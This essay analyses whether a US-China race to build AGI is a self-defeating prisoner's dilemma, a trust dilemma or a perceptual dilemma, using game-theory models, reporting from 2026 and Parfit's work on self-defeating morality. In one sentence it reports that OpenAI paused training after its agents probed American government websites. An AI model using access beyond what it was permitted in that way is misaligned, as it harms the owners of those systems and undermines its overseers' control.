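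The simplest argument against premise 3 is based on that last possibility. A race is not self-defeating if the technology is safe enough and useful enough even to the loser. But this is true only in a narrow range of cases unless one thinks catastrophe is not much worse than defeat.

The 10 percent figure doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, even though people usually cite fear of losing as the reason to race, because a nation can't lose to a rival that builds nothing. Fear of losing matters only to a nation that doubts its rival has stopped. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a rival that pauses may still win, so a larger winner's advantage makes a nation more tempted to exploit even honest restraint. By this reasoning, selfish nations would find it easier to keep a verifiable ban than a promise to build the same thing carefully.

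Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that a race would threaten each nation with war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so both would strongly prefer a joint halt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a nation should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so inspections would not need to be perfect. But this result depends almost entirely on how much better they assume joint restraint is than a race.

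The most pessimistic model concerns a race that has already begun. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a catastrophe that strikes everyone cannot deter a race, however severe the catastrophe. A nation deciding whether to release AGI before its rival expects the same ruin whether its own system fails or its rival's does. The harm therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the advantage of being first. Tan concludes that rational nations would release systems even when they expected to be worse off for it.

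Tan's two main assumptions are that second place is worth almost nothing and that a nation cannot reduce the risk of ruin by waiting. Both are open to doubt. If careful developers are less likely to lose control and sometimes win, the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out, because a nation's care makes ruin less likely. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing, since Abraham and colleagues ask whether nations will start to race, while Tan takes the rival's haste as given.

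He proposes two remedies. One is to share the prize, which lowers the reward for being first. The other is to make whichever nation releases a dangerous system liable for the damage to both, which is twice what it would count if it thought only of its own loss. Liability helps because it falls only on the nation that caused the harm, so it does not cancel out when a nation compares causing a catastrophe with suffering one that its rival caused. A government with a conscience might restrain itself in a similar way if it thought causing a catastrophe was worse than suffering one.

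### Racing over many years

So far we have assumed that each nation chooses only once. In practice governments can change course every year, and repeated dealings often help people cooperate. Two farmers who share a well have good reason to be fair to each other if both expect to need it next summer.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model by letting both countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round before then brings some income from ordinary AI. The two countries might agree to develop AI carefully, on the understanding that if either hurries even once, both will hurry from then on. This threat works only if the countries care enough about the future.

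Suppose, as before, that hurrying alone improves a country's expected prize by 12 and the shared danger reduces its payoff by 3. Suppose also that in each round before AGI arrives, joint caution earns 1 more than joint haste, and hurrying alone earns 3 more than joint haste. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, the threat of punishment is enough to keep both countries careful. If the chance is one in two, the threat is too weak, because the game will probably end before the punishment does much harm.

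The agreement is therefore weakest as AGI comes close, when it matters most. Two governments may restrain themselves for years and then find that neither has much left to fear from breaking its word. The agreement also helps only if each can see what the other is doing, since neither can punish a violation it doesn't know about. But another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate as development goes on, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

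### Selfish restraint and impartial racing

Two nations that favor themselves will not necessarily race. The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues apply to states that give foreigners no weight at all, and even these states both pause when the feared catastrophe is bad enough, because it would harm them too. If two selfish nations race even though a joint pause would have been stable, they have either misjudged the danger or failed to trust each other.

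But selfishness is a poor safeguard. A selfish government considers only harm to its own nation, so a danger that fell mainly on Uruguay would do little to restrain Washington or Beijing. It also takes a greater fear of catastrophe to restrain a selfish government than one with some concern for foreigners, as in the RAND example. Partiality therefore makes a race more likely, though not inevitable.

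A race can result even if neither government favors its own people. Suppose both count everyone in the world equally but disagree about whose lead would be better for the world. Each thinks that a lead by its own side would be worth 8 to humanity, a lead by the other side 2, and joint restraint 6. Each values a joint race at 4, a little below the average of the two leads because of the danger. Each therefore prefers to race whether the other side holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (4 rather than 2). So both race, although both consider that outcome worse than joint restraint.

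Here each government makes the agent-neutral case for its own lead. The game has the same structure as the selfish prisoner's dilemma, but better evidence could in principle end the rivalry, because two impartial governments want the same thing and at least one of them is mistaken about how to get it. Selfish governments can agree about every fact and still want opposite things.

Impartial governments would also have to count the danger to everyone, which could change their choice. If each valued a joint race at only 1, it would rather let the other side lead than race against it. But each would still want to race if the other gave way, and might hurry in the hope of making it do so. Both governments might therefore keep racing even if they were persuaded to give up national partiality.

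## Whether the United States and China are caught in such a race

The models above start from assumed preferences, and modest changes to them turn one game into another. To find out which game the United States and China are in, we need to know how each government ranks the four outcomes (joint restraint, a joint race, and either side racing alone) and how it thinks the other ranks them. A psychologist studied almost the same questions during the nuclear arms race.

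### How the nuclear rivals saw each other

Game theorists used to model the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) tested that model by examining what people in politics wanted. It used surveys of the United States Senate and of "surrogate Soviet political elites", who stood in for the leadership in Moscow, along with both governments' public statements.

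The results fit a different game, which Plous called a perceptual dilemma. Each side most wanted both to disarm, but believed the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

This mistake can cause an arms race by itself. Suppose each side values joint disarmament at 3, being armed alone at 2, a joint buildup at 1 and being disarmed alone at 0. These are the preferences of a trust dilemma, and a side that holds them should disarm if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. But suppose each side wrongly thinks the other values being armed alone at 4. A rival with those preferences would arm whatever the other side did, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So each side expects the other to arm and arms too, because 1 is better than 0, and each can then point to the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

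Even if Washington learned that Moscow really preferred joint disarmament, Moscow would still expect Washington to arm, and so would go on arming. Washington would have to keep its weapons until it had changed Moscow's expectation too.

Plous (1993) noted in *The Nuclear Arms Race* that American and Soviet preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that only the more recent evidence pointed to a perceptual dilemma. Two rivals can evidently move from one game to another, so a description of the AI rivalry that is right this year may be wrong in three years.

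These surveys probably overstate the wish for joint disarmament, because a senator who would secretly like his country to be the only one with nuclear weapons is unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire. The Soviet stand-ins may also have answered differently than Soviet leaders would have. The senators' answers about Moscow are probably more reliable, since an American politician had little reason to hide a low opinion of the Soviet Union.

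A similar survey on AI would ask officials in Washington and Beijing to rank the four outcomes for their own country and guess the other government's ranking. Public statements and actions in both countries offer partial evidence on both questions.

### Whether China is racing

In 2025 the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that public evidence did not show China racing to build AGI. Chinese spending on AI is consistent with this conclusion, because a government could spend heavily on AI for factories, hospitals and the police without aiming to reach AGI first.

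Some of the news since then suggests a race. The strongest evidence comes from Mint, which reported that Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Anthropic's Mythos and that the founder of Z.AI planned to spend two years on systems that improve themselves. A government that speeds up because a rival has just released something is at least responding to that rival. But Z.AI's plan is only one company's, and Mythos finds security flaws, so any government with computer networks to protect would want something like it.

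China's chip purchases are evidence against such a race. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy from the United States under license. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that they were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would presumably buy every chip it could. Beijing seems willing to accept a delay to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

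Chinese buyers may be ordering few of these chips because they fear that Washington will withdraw the licenses, or because China expects a long race and prefers its own chips. Bessent was also defending his government's export policy, so he had a motive to describe China as far behind. Still, so few orders for the best available chip would be surprising in an all-out sprint.

Chinese advisers have also explained why they don't want to slow down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, in The Free Press Journal, relays the South China Morning Post's account of a Hong Kong forum where several of them responded to American executives who had called for slower development. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should restrict only systems that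 could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report accidents.

Both men said a general slowdown was unnecessary, which is a judgment about the danger. Neither, at least in this account, argued that China must beat the United States. Gao's exception is also wide, because systems that rewrite their own goals are a large part of what worries people who want a slowdown. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed out that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits. This is a weakness in Gao's approach, because a rule that applies only from that moment may apply too late.

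These men advise the government but do not speak for it. Their remarks show that an influential group in China opposes slowing down for reasons that would hold even if there were no rival, but they can't show what Xi would do if Washington offered to stop.

### How far the Americans have slowed down

The clearest signs of restraint have come from American companies. Within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, replied that "Dario is right". Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites. Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November (the date is from the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Both said their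 companies had slowed internal work in recent months. Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

A company that chooses to slow down gives better evidence of its preferences than one that only states them. Altman said that the slowdown had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, he was willing to give up some of its competitive position for safety. But OpenAI's closest competitors are American, so he may have meant the ground it lost to them and not to any Chinese company.

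Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Slowing down within a lead carries little risk, so his willingness to do it doesn't show that he would accept falling behind. What he would do if the two countries were level is a better test of his preferences, and he has partly answered that question by asking for limits that both countries could verify, as someone in a trust dilemma would.

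American officials, by contrast, speak of AI as a contest. In September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. On 20 November Bessent repeated that the United States "must stay ahead". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump, on his return from Shenzhen, repeated his September slogan to reporters: "Whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" ("super intelligence") for AI. He also said that selling advanced chips abroad had let other countries catch up, and that he would forbid American companies to build data centers outside the United States. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

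Johnson's objection that China would exploit a moratorium is consistent with a trust dilemma, since a politician in one would say the same about a rival he expected to race. Trump's slogan, by contrast, would be a reason to race even if China stopped.

But Trump has also said things that don't fit the slogan well. Frudd quotes him as telling Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that the two countries would work on them together. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He may want safety rules as long as they cost very little, which would be consistent with nearly everything he has said.

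### How each side reads the other

The perceptual dilemma depends on what each side believes about the other, and there is more public evidence about this. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported in the Global Times that Chinese experts saw no real quarrel between Amodei and Johnson. The experts saw both the call to slow down and the refusal to stop as ways to contain China and keep American control of the technology. Two days later, the newspaper's investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the executives wanted to protect their dominance of the market. It pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

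People who hold this view will be very hard to reassure, because they take an American refusal to slow down as a sign of ambition and an offer to slow down as a cleverer way of pursuing it. Similarly, Plous's senators and Soviet stand-ins each seem to have been sure that the other side wanted to be the only one armed.

The Chinese experts' suspicions are partly right about what Amodei's proposal would do to China, however, even if they are wrong about his motives. His essay also says that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. A Chinese reader can fairly object that this plan leaves China behind whether or not anyone slows down.

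Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes what may be the corresponding mistake on the American side. Qian studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research center on AI governance. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks existing policies imply that a larger lead is always better.

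Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but Qian observes that Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or about to win. She traces much of this to the shock when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek turned out much better than Americans had expected. In her view, people have since mistaken China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the general situation. If she is right, a bigger American lead would not calm these fears, because they did not arise from the lead being too small.

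Qian's argument is persuasive about China's capabilities, but Plous's perceptual dilemma was about preferences. Americans could exaggerate how fast China is moving and still be right that it would take the lead if it could. Her evidence therefore supports only part of the perceptual reading, that Americans feel more threatened than the facts warrant.

Her question about the size of the lead also bears on what Americans want. An official who seeks safety should be able to say, at least roughly, how large a lead would be enough. One who can't may be anxious, as Qian believes, or may simply want to be as far ahead as possible, which is a positional aim that no agreement between equals could satisfy.

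### What the talks have produced

Meanwhile, the two governments started to talk. Before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, American officials announced plans for an incident line that each government could use to tell the other about AI emergencies. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

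The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes a first round of AI talks in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and says the next was set for 27 November. Discussing his hopes for that round on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would go on competing but had to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they would share methods for testing AI and open a direct channel for serious incidents.

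Two days later, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, particularly on Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

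Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed more specifically that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The two governments have also not explained how it would work or be verified, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

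The agreement on military AI may be worth having. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to act faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. Keeping a promise to have a person involved would therefore slow an army somewhat.

The agreement, though, provides little evidence about the race to develop AI. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The incident line also provides little evidence. Two shipping companies could compete fiercely for the fastest Atlantic crossing and still agree to warn each other about icebergs, since the warnings don't slow either ship. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma would accept such arrangements as readily as governments in a trust dilemma.

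Even these modest arrangements have an uncertain future. The Free Press Journal described the status of the dialogue and the incident line as unclear, and the South China Morning Post noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the Shenzhen summit. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said that the two countries first had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The proposal is sensible, but it shows how much basic work remained.

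The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a more ambitious proposal in the opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 24 November 2026). He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Testing before release takes time, so an agreement to require it would slow both countries somewhat. Accepting such a requirement would reveal much more about a government's preferences than accepting a telephone line.

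### Which game the evidence fits

The best evidence for a prisoner's dilemma is Trump's slogan. The United States has also refused to say how large a lead would be enough, which is consistent with such a dilemma. The evidence on the Chinese side is much weaker, because Chen's language of rivalry could also reflect a wish only to catch up.

A prisoner's dilemma also requires both sides to prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good". If he believes this, he probably doesn't think a race is worse than joint restraint, and so faces no dilemma as he sees it. Gao and Gong may think something similar about China, since they see a general slowdown as a loss with little benefit.

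This does not refute premise 3, which is about whether both nations would end up worse off by their own aims. A father who drives fast because he thinks the road is dry wants to get his children home safely, but if the road is icy, his speed makes that less likely. If racing is as dangerous as Amodei believes, both nations could be defeating their own aims even while their governments are satisfied with their policies. Leaders' beliefs about the danger help predict whether they will race, but whether they will regret it depends on how large the danger is.

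The case for a trust dilemma rests mostly on people outside government. Amodei would accept limits that bound both countries. The advisers in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, but they and their fellow panelists saw room for cooperation with Washington on safety. Each side also suspects the other of wanting to dominate, and in a trust dilemma such suspicion is enough to keep a race going. But neither president has said that he would hold back if the other did. Trump came closest when he talked of "moderate regulations", but he attached his condition about trillions of dollars.

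The two countries may also want different things, in which case there is no single race. The United States wants to stay ahead in the most advanced systems, while China may mainly want to make its own chips and spread useful AI through its economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, the small orders for the H200, and the advisers' argument that development should continue for its own sake all fit this account.

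If China is not trying to win, the United States would be accepting the dangers of haste by mistake, and not because a rival had forced it to. American companies might still hurry to beat one another, and they would then be citing China as the reason for a race mostly among companies in California.

This account has two weaknesses. The reports about Mythos and Z.AI suggest that China's aims may have moved closer to America's since 2025. Even if the two countries began with different aims, the American restrictions may be changing China's. A country that merely wants enough computing power may decide, if its rival keeps cutting off the supply, that it will never be safe until it is ahead.

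The plain prisoner's dilemma is probably the least well supported description of both governments. It requires each to be determined to keep racing even if its rival stopped, and only Trump's remarks come close to expressing that. The evidence about China is not enough to choose confidently between a trust dilemma and a difference of aims. People on both sides are confident about the other's intentions well beyond what the evidence supports.

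### What evidence would settle the question

The accounts make different predictions about how one country reacts to the other. In a trust dilemma, China's pace would depend on what it expected the United States to do, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would not. If China has different aims, it would follow its own plans regardless, and its spending on the largest training runs would not depend on what American laboratories did. Beijing's reported push to match Mythos counts against this last account, but it is a single case.

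It would help more to see what happened after a costly and visible act of restraint. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1987), a follow-up to the 1985 paper, reports an experiment along these lines, in which some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. Keeping to the status quo sustained competition in both games. Disarmament initiatives brought significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because a conciliatory move can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side wants, but it can't remove a real wish to be ahead.

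Unlike governments, experimental participants don't risk their country's independence if they guess wrong. But the result suggests that one of the two countries could try delaying a major system for several months, letting the other confirm the delay and asking it to do the same. For China to see an American delay as conciliatory, the United States would probably have to avoid announcing new chip restrictions in the same week, as it did before the Shenzhen summit. Otherwise Beijing could reasonably conclude that the delay was another part of a plan to keep China behind.

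Either country could delay first, but the United States can do so more safely because it is ahead. If China matched an American delay, this would be strong evidence that it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The American lead would make a refusal harder to interpret, because China might want to be ahead or might only want to catch up before agreeing to stop.

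## Parfit's argument that a self-defeating morality must be revised

Under premise 4, a permission is void or limited if two nations that act on it both end up worse by their own aims. Derek Parfit gave the most developed argument for a claim like this, first in an article, *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit, 1979), and then in full in his book *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). He directed it at common-sense morality, the ordinary belief that people owe special care to their children, friends, patients, clients and fellow citizens.

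Anyone who accepts such a morality has moral aims. A mother, for example, ought to try to keep her own child from harm. Parfit calls a morality *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's own moral aims are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. "Directly" means that this happens because everyone does what the morality requires, not because they try and fail, like a man who tries so hard to fall asleep that he stays awake.

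A morality that gives everyone the same aim can't be self-defeating in this sense. If two governments want to save as many lives as possible, and together they do so, each has done what its morality requires. The problem arises only under an agent-relative morality, which tells each government to look after different people.

### The Parents' Dilemma and two floods

In the Parents' Dilemma, two strangers each have a child in danger, and they can't communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. Each parent does better for their own child by saving that child, whatever the other parent does. But if both do so, both children suffer the greater harm. In an extreme version, each parent has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children survive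 instead of six.

Parfit notes that lawyers can face the same problem with their clients, and governments with their citizens. Even entirely unselfish people can face it, because it comes from giving priority to anyone, whether oneself or others.

Suppose floods strike two neighboring countries, A and B, on the same night and cut the telephone lines between them. The floods strand 40,000 people in each country. Because of where the roads run, each government's boats can reach either 10,000 of its own people or 30,000 of the other country's. No one is within reach of both governments' boats. The table shows how many people survive.

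| | B rescues its own people | B rescues A's people |
|---|---|---|
| A rescues its own people | 10,000 in each country | 40,000 in A, none in B |
| A rescues B's people | none in A, 40,000 in B | 30,000 in each country |

A saves 10,000 more of its own people by sending its boats to them, whatever B does. The same is true of B. If both governments follow a morality that puts compatriots first, each country has 10,000 survivors, but if both send their boats to the other's people, each has 30,000.

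A government will fall into this trap only if it is quite partial, giving a foreigner's welfare a weight *w* of less than 1/3 of a compatriot's. But milder partiality is also self-defeating when less is at stake. If the boats could reach only 12,000 foreigners, a government with a *w* of 0.8 would rescue its own 10,000, because it would count the 12,000 as 9,600. In general, if each government can save *r* times as many foreigners as compatriots, partiality is self-defeating when *r* is more than 1 but less than 1/*w*. More partial governments therefore fall into the trap more often, and lose more lives when they do.

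Restraint in AI resembles rescuing the other country's people, since a country that holds back gives up an advantage and spares its rival a larger loss. Under the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, the loss is three times the advantage, as in the floods.

### Why self-defeat counts against a morality

The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself is also directly collectively self-defeating. Parfit's example is the original prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. But whatever the other does, each prisoner serves two years less by confessing. If both follow the theory, they both confess, and each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent.

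Parfit denies that this refutes the theory of self-interest. The theory concerns what is rational for one person, and each prisoner does serve less time than if he had kept silent. The harm to him comes from the other prisoner's confession. In a review, *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989), the philosopher Robert Adams compares the theory to a coach's advice in a competitive sport. The coach doesn't promise that her advice will work as well if the other team follows it too.

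Parfit thinks that morality is different because it is a collective code, an answer to the question of how we should all act. Unlike a coach's advice, it can't be good if it would be useless once everyone followed it. He thinks most accounts of morality support him. By Kant's test, no parent could will that all parents favor their own children when this would be worse for every child. If morality instead consists of rules that members of a society would rationally agree to, they would not agree to a rule with this result.

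A defender of common-sense morality might say that the result of the floods is sad but proves nothing, since the governments could have avoided it only by wrongly abandoning their own people. Parfit answers that this assumes that rescuing one's own people is right in such a case, which is the point in dispute. The defender also can't say that it doesn't matter whether the governments achieve their aims. If it didn't matter whether citizens drowned, the duty to protect them would be a pointless test of a government's obedience.

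Parfit's argument does not assume consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, though the defender might also suspect that it does. His complaint is that fewer of A's people survive, which is worse by the standards of a government that cares especially about A, and that fewer of B's people survive, which is worse by the standards of B's government. It does not rest on the total number of survivors, so the argument should trouble even a patriot who gives no thought to foreigners.

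Parfit's most persuasive point concerns promises. Suppose someone repairs the telephone line, so that each government can offer to rescue the other's people if the other will do the same. If both promise and keep their word, 30,000 of A's people will be saved instead of 10,000. The special duty of A's government to its citizens therefore requires it to promise not to give them priority. Thomas Hobbes similarly said that people should lay down their liberty if others do so too. Parfit's argument needs no theory about the nature of morality, but it shows only that governments that favor their own people ought to make such an agreement, not what they should do when no agreement is possible.

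### Doubts about the collective code

Adams doesn't accept that a morality has to succeed when everyone follows it, and calls the requirement implausibly romantic. He asks why a morality should be faulted because a rival morality would do better if everyone followed it perfectly, when nobody expects that to happen. He grants that a morality must be fit to teach and practice in public, and that bad results from doing so might be a serious criticism. But he thinks the results of teaching a morality are very different from the results of perfect obedience to it.

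His point matters for AI because a rule of mutual restraint might work well if both countries obeyed it but badly if one secretly cheated. Parfit compares everyone following a morality with nobody following it, which leaves out this danger, though his revisions, described below, partly allow for it.

*Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) raises a different doubt with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. You are in a prisoner's dilemma with an alien that cares only about making paperclips. If you both cooperate, two billion people and two paperclips are saved. If you both refuse, one billion people and one paperclip are saved. Whatever the alien does, refusing saves a billion more people and only two fewer paperclips. If your choice can't affect the alien's, refusing seems benevolent. Chappell suggests that cooperation may be valuable only as a means to worthwhile goals.

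This lesson doesn't transfer easily to two nations. A paperclip is worth almost nothing, but the 30,000 foreigners on their roofs matter as much as anyone. In the floods, cooperating and being benevolent mean doing the same thing, as Chappell says they usually do in real life. An American could use the case of the alien to argue against restraint in AI only if he thought that what China stood to lose was nearly worthless.

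*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) argues that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory about what people ought to do. We can ask what two governments should do together, or what one of them should do given what it expects of the other. The answers may differ without contradiction, because the options differ. Fullhart thinks only an answer to the second question can guide action, since neither government can choose for both.

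Fullhart supports this with a story about 100,000 people in a dictatorship who wear bracelets that deliver shocks. One afternoon the bracelets stop working. If everyone takes theirs off, the regime will fall. If even one person doesn't, the government will torture and execute those who did. Fullhart concludes that each person should leave the bracelet on, because somebody is sure to lose their nerve.

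That is surely right, but it only shows that people should take account of what others will do. If a government expects its rival to hold back, its own restraint would not be futile. Fullhart would still advise a self-interested prisoner to confess if he expected the other to stay silent. Whether a government that also owes something to foreigners may likewise put itself first is a moral question, and his point about information doesn't answer it.

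### The revisions and the threshold *k*

Parfit proposes to revise common-sense morality only where it is self-defeating, so people would not have to abandon special duties altogether. Under his first revision, R1, everyone should ideally do whatever will better achieve the moral aims of each when common-sense morality is self-defeating. Ideally, then, both governments should send their boats across the border.

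R1 assumes that everyone will cooperate. The second revision, R2, concerns what one person should do when some others won't. Parfit states it for parents who can contribute to something that would benefit all their children. Each parent ought to contribute if they believe that there will be at least *k* contributors, where *k* is the smallest number of contributors for which each contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed.

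An example with ten countries shows how to find *k*. Each country can spend its money on clinics that save 10,000 of its own people, or on a shared vaccine, where each country's contribution saves 3,000 people in every country. If nobody pays for the vaccine, each country saves 10,000 of its own people. If three pay, the vaccine saves only 9,000 people in each of those three countries. If four pay, it saves 12,000 in each of the four, so *k* is 4. If all ten pay, it saves 30,000 in each country.

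If four countries were paying, any one of them could save more of its own citizens by dropping out. It would save 9,000 through the vaccine and 10,000 through its clinics, a total of 19,000 instead of 12,000. Parfit therefore thinks that a country's love of its own people is not enough to keep it in such a scheme, and that a moral requirement is needed. He adds that countries that stay out are free riders. The six that paid nothing would each save 22,000 of their own people, partly at the expense of the four that paid.

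With two nations, *k* is 2, because each comes out ahead only if both rescue the other's people. If only one government does so, it loses all 40,000 of its own. So each nation should restrain itself if the other will, but may otherwise favor its own people.

Parfit states a parallel rule, R3, for special duties in general, including those to fellow citizens. As worded, it requires at least *k* "others" to act in the same way, a condition two nations could never meet. He must have meant *k* to include the person deciding, and Adams takes him to mean that *k* − 1 others are enough.

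Parfit makes an exception for some parents but not for governments. If loving one's children makes it impossible to let one of them die in order to save three of a stranger's, he thinks it is better to keep the love, even though the stranger's children die. But he writes that governments ought to be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens. This seems right, since a health minister doesn't need to love anyone to do her job well.

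### Which rivalries the argument covers

The argument applies only when each member of the group does worse, which excludes many contests. In one example from Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses, the follower races, and only the leader is worse off than under a joint pause. Parfit's argument provides no objection to the follower, because the follower's partiality achieves its aims. Adams suspects that cases with winners and losers are far more common than cases where everybody loses. The argument also does not apply to a race that benefits both rivals and harms only Uruguay, since Uruguayans are outside the group. The objection to such a race has to come from the limits on what one nation may do to another.

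Parfit's charge also doesn't apply to rivalry for its own sake. Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, points out that it doesn't cover cases where people owe their own group a comparative good, such as a lead over a rival. Parfit's argument therefore has most force against the modest patriot who wants his country to be safe and prosperous, and least against the one who only wants it to win.

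Parfit described the reasoning by which the United States and the Soviet Union should each secretly develop new weapons, but he had doubts about it. One side's secret research may not influence the other, though each can see what weapons the other deploys. The choice also recurs, so restraint now may bring restraint later, and it is no longer certain that building weapons is better for the side that does it. The same doubts apply to AI, where a company can hide a training run more easily than a release.

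Trust dilemmas raise a further difficulty. In a trust dilemma, nations that match each other are following a morality that favors compatriots whether both race or both hold back, so following it isn't certain to make things worse. Parfit concluded that consequentialism is indeterminate in similar cases, which he thought a less serious fault than being self-defeating. The evidence on whether either government would restrain itself is too limited to rule out a trust dilemma between Washington and Beijing. If they are in one, their partiality isn't self-defeating by Parfit's definition.

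Uncertainty about the danger of AI is less of an obstacle. Nobody is certain that a race would end in disaster, but Parfit allows for what he calls a risky dilemma, which requires only that each side's pursuit of an expected benefit impose an expected loss on everyone.

### Whether ordinary morality already has the answer

Several philosophers replied to Parfit in 1986 that common-sense morality doesn't need his revisions. Adams illustrates one of these replies, Arthur Kuflik's, with Parfit's example of poor fishermen on an overfished lake. Each can feed his children slightly better by catching all he can, but if nobody holds back, all the children go hungry. Kuflik argued that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to try hard to agree on limits. It also condemns a man who fishes without restraint while enough others are holding back, because he makes his children free riders.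 Parfit conceded the point that same year.

Kieran Setiya also argued, in 1999, that ordinary morality already avoids self-defeat. If these critics are right, few people ever held the morality that Parfit attacked, in which parents do their best for their own children whatever others do. Ordinary morality would then already require the two nations to look for an agreement and forbid either to exploit the other's restraint. This is close to what R1 and R3 require, so the dispute is mainly about whether the duty Parfit described is new.

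Lanning Sowden, another of the 1986 critics, thought Parfit had assumed consequentialism after all. Adams develops the objection by comparing two doctors who care about their patients in different ways. One aims to do what is best for the patient in front of her. The other aims to have done the best for all her patients by the end of her career, and might neglect today's patient to earn money for better equipment. Adams thinks many people would side with the first doctor. Since she never aimed at the best overall result, it is hard to see why her morality fails if it doesn't produce that result.

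The objection works better for doctors than for governments. A government's duty to protect its people is mostly a duty to see that they are safe, and it hardly matters who keeps them safe. A minister who preferred 10,000 citizens rescued by national boats to 30,000 rescued by foreign ones would have misunderstood her job. Parfit makes a similar point about parents, who would be wrong to insist on rescuing their child themselves if someone else were more likely to succeed.

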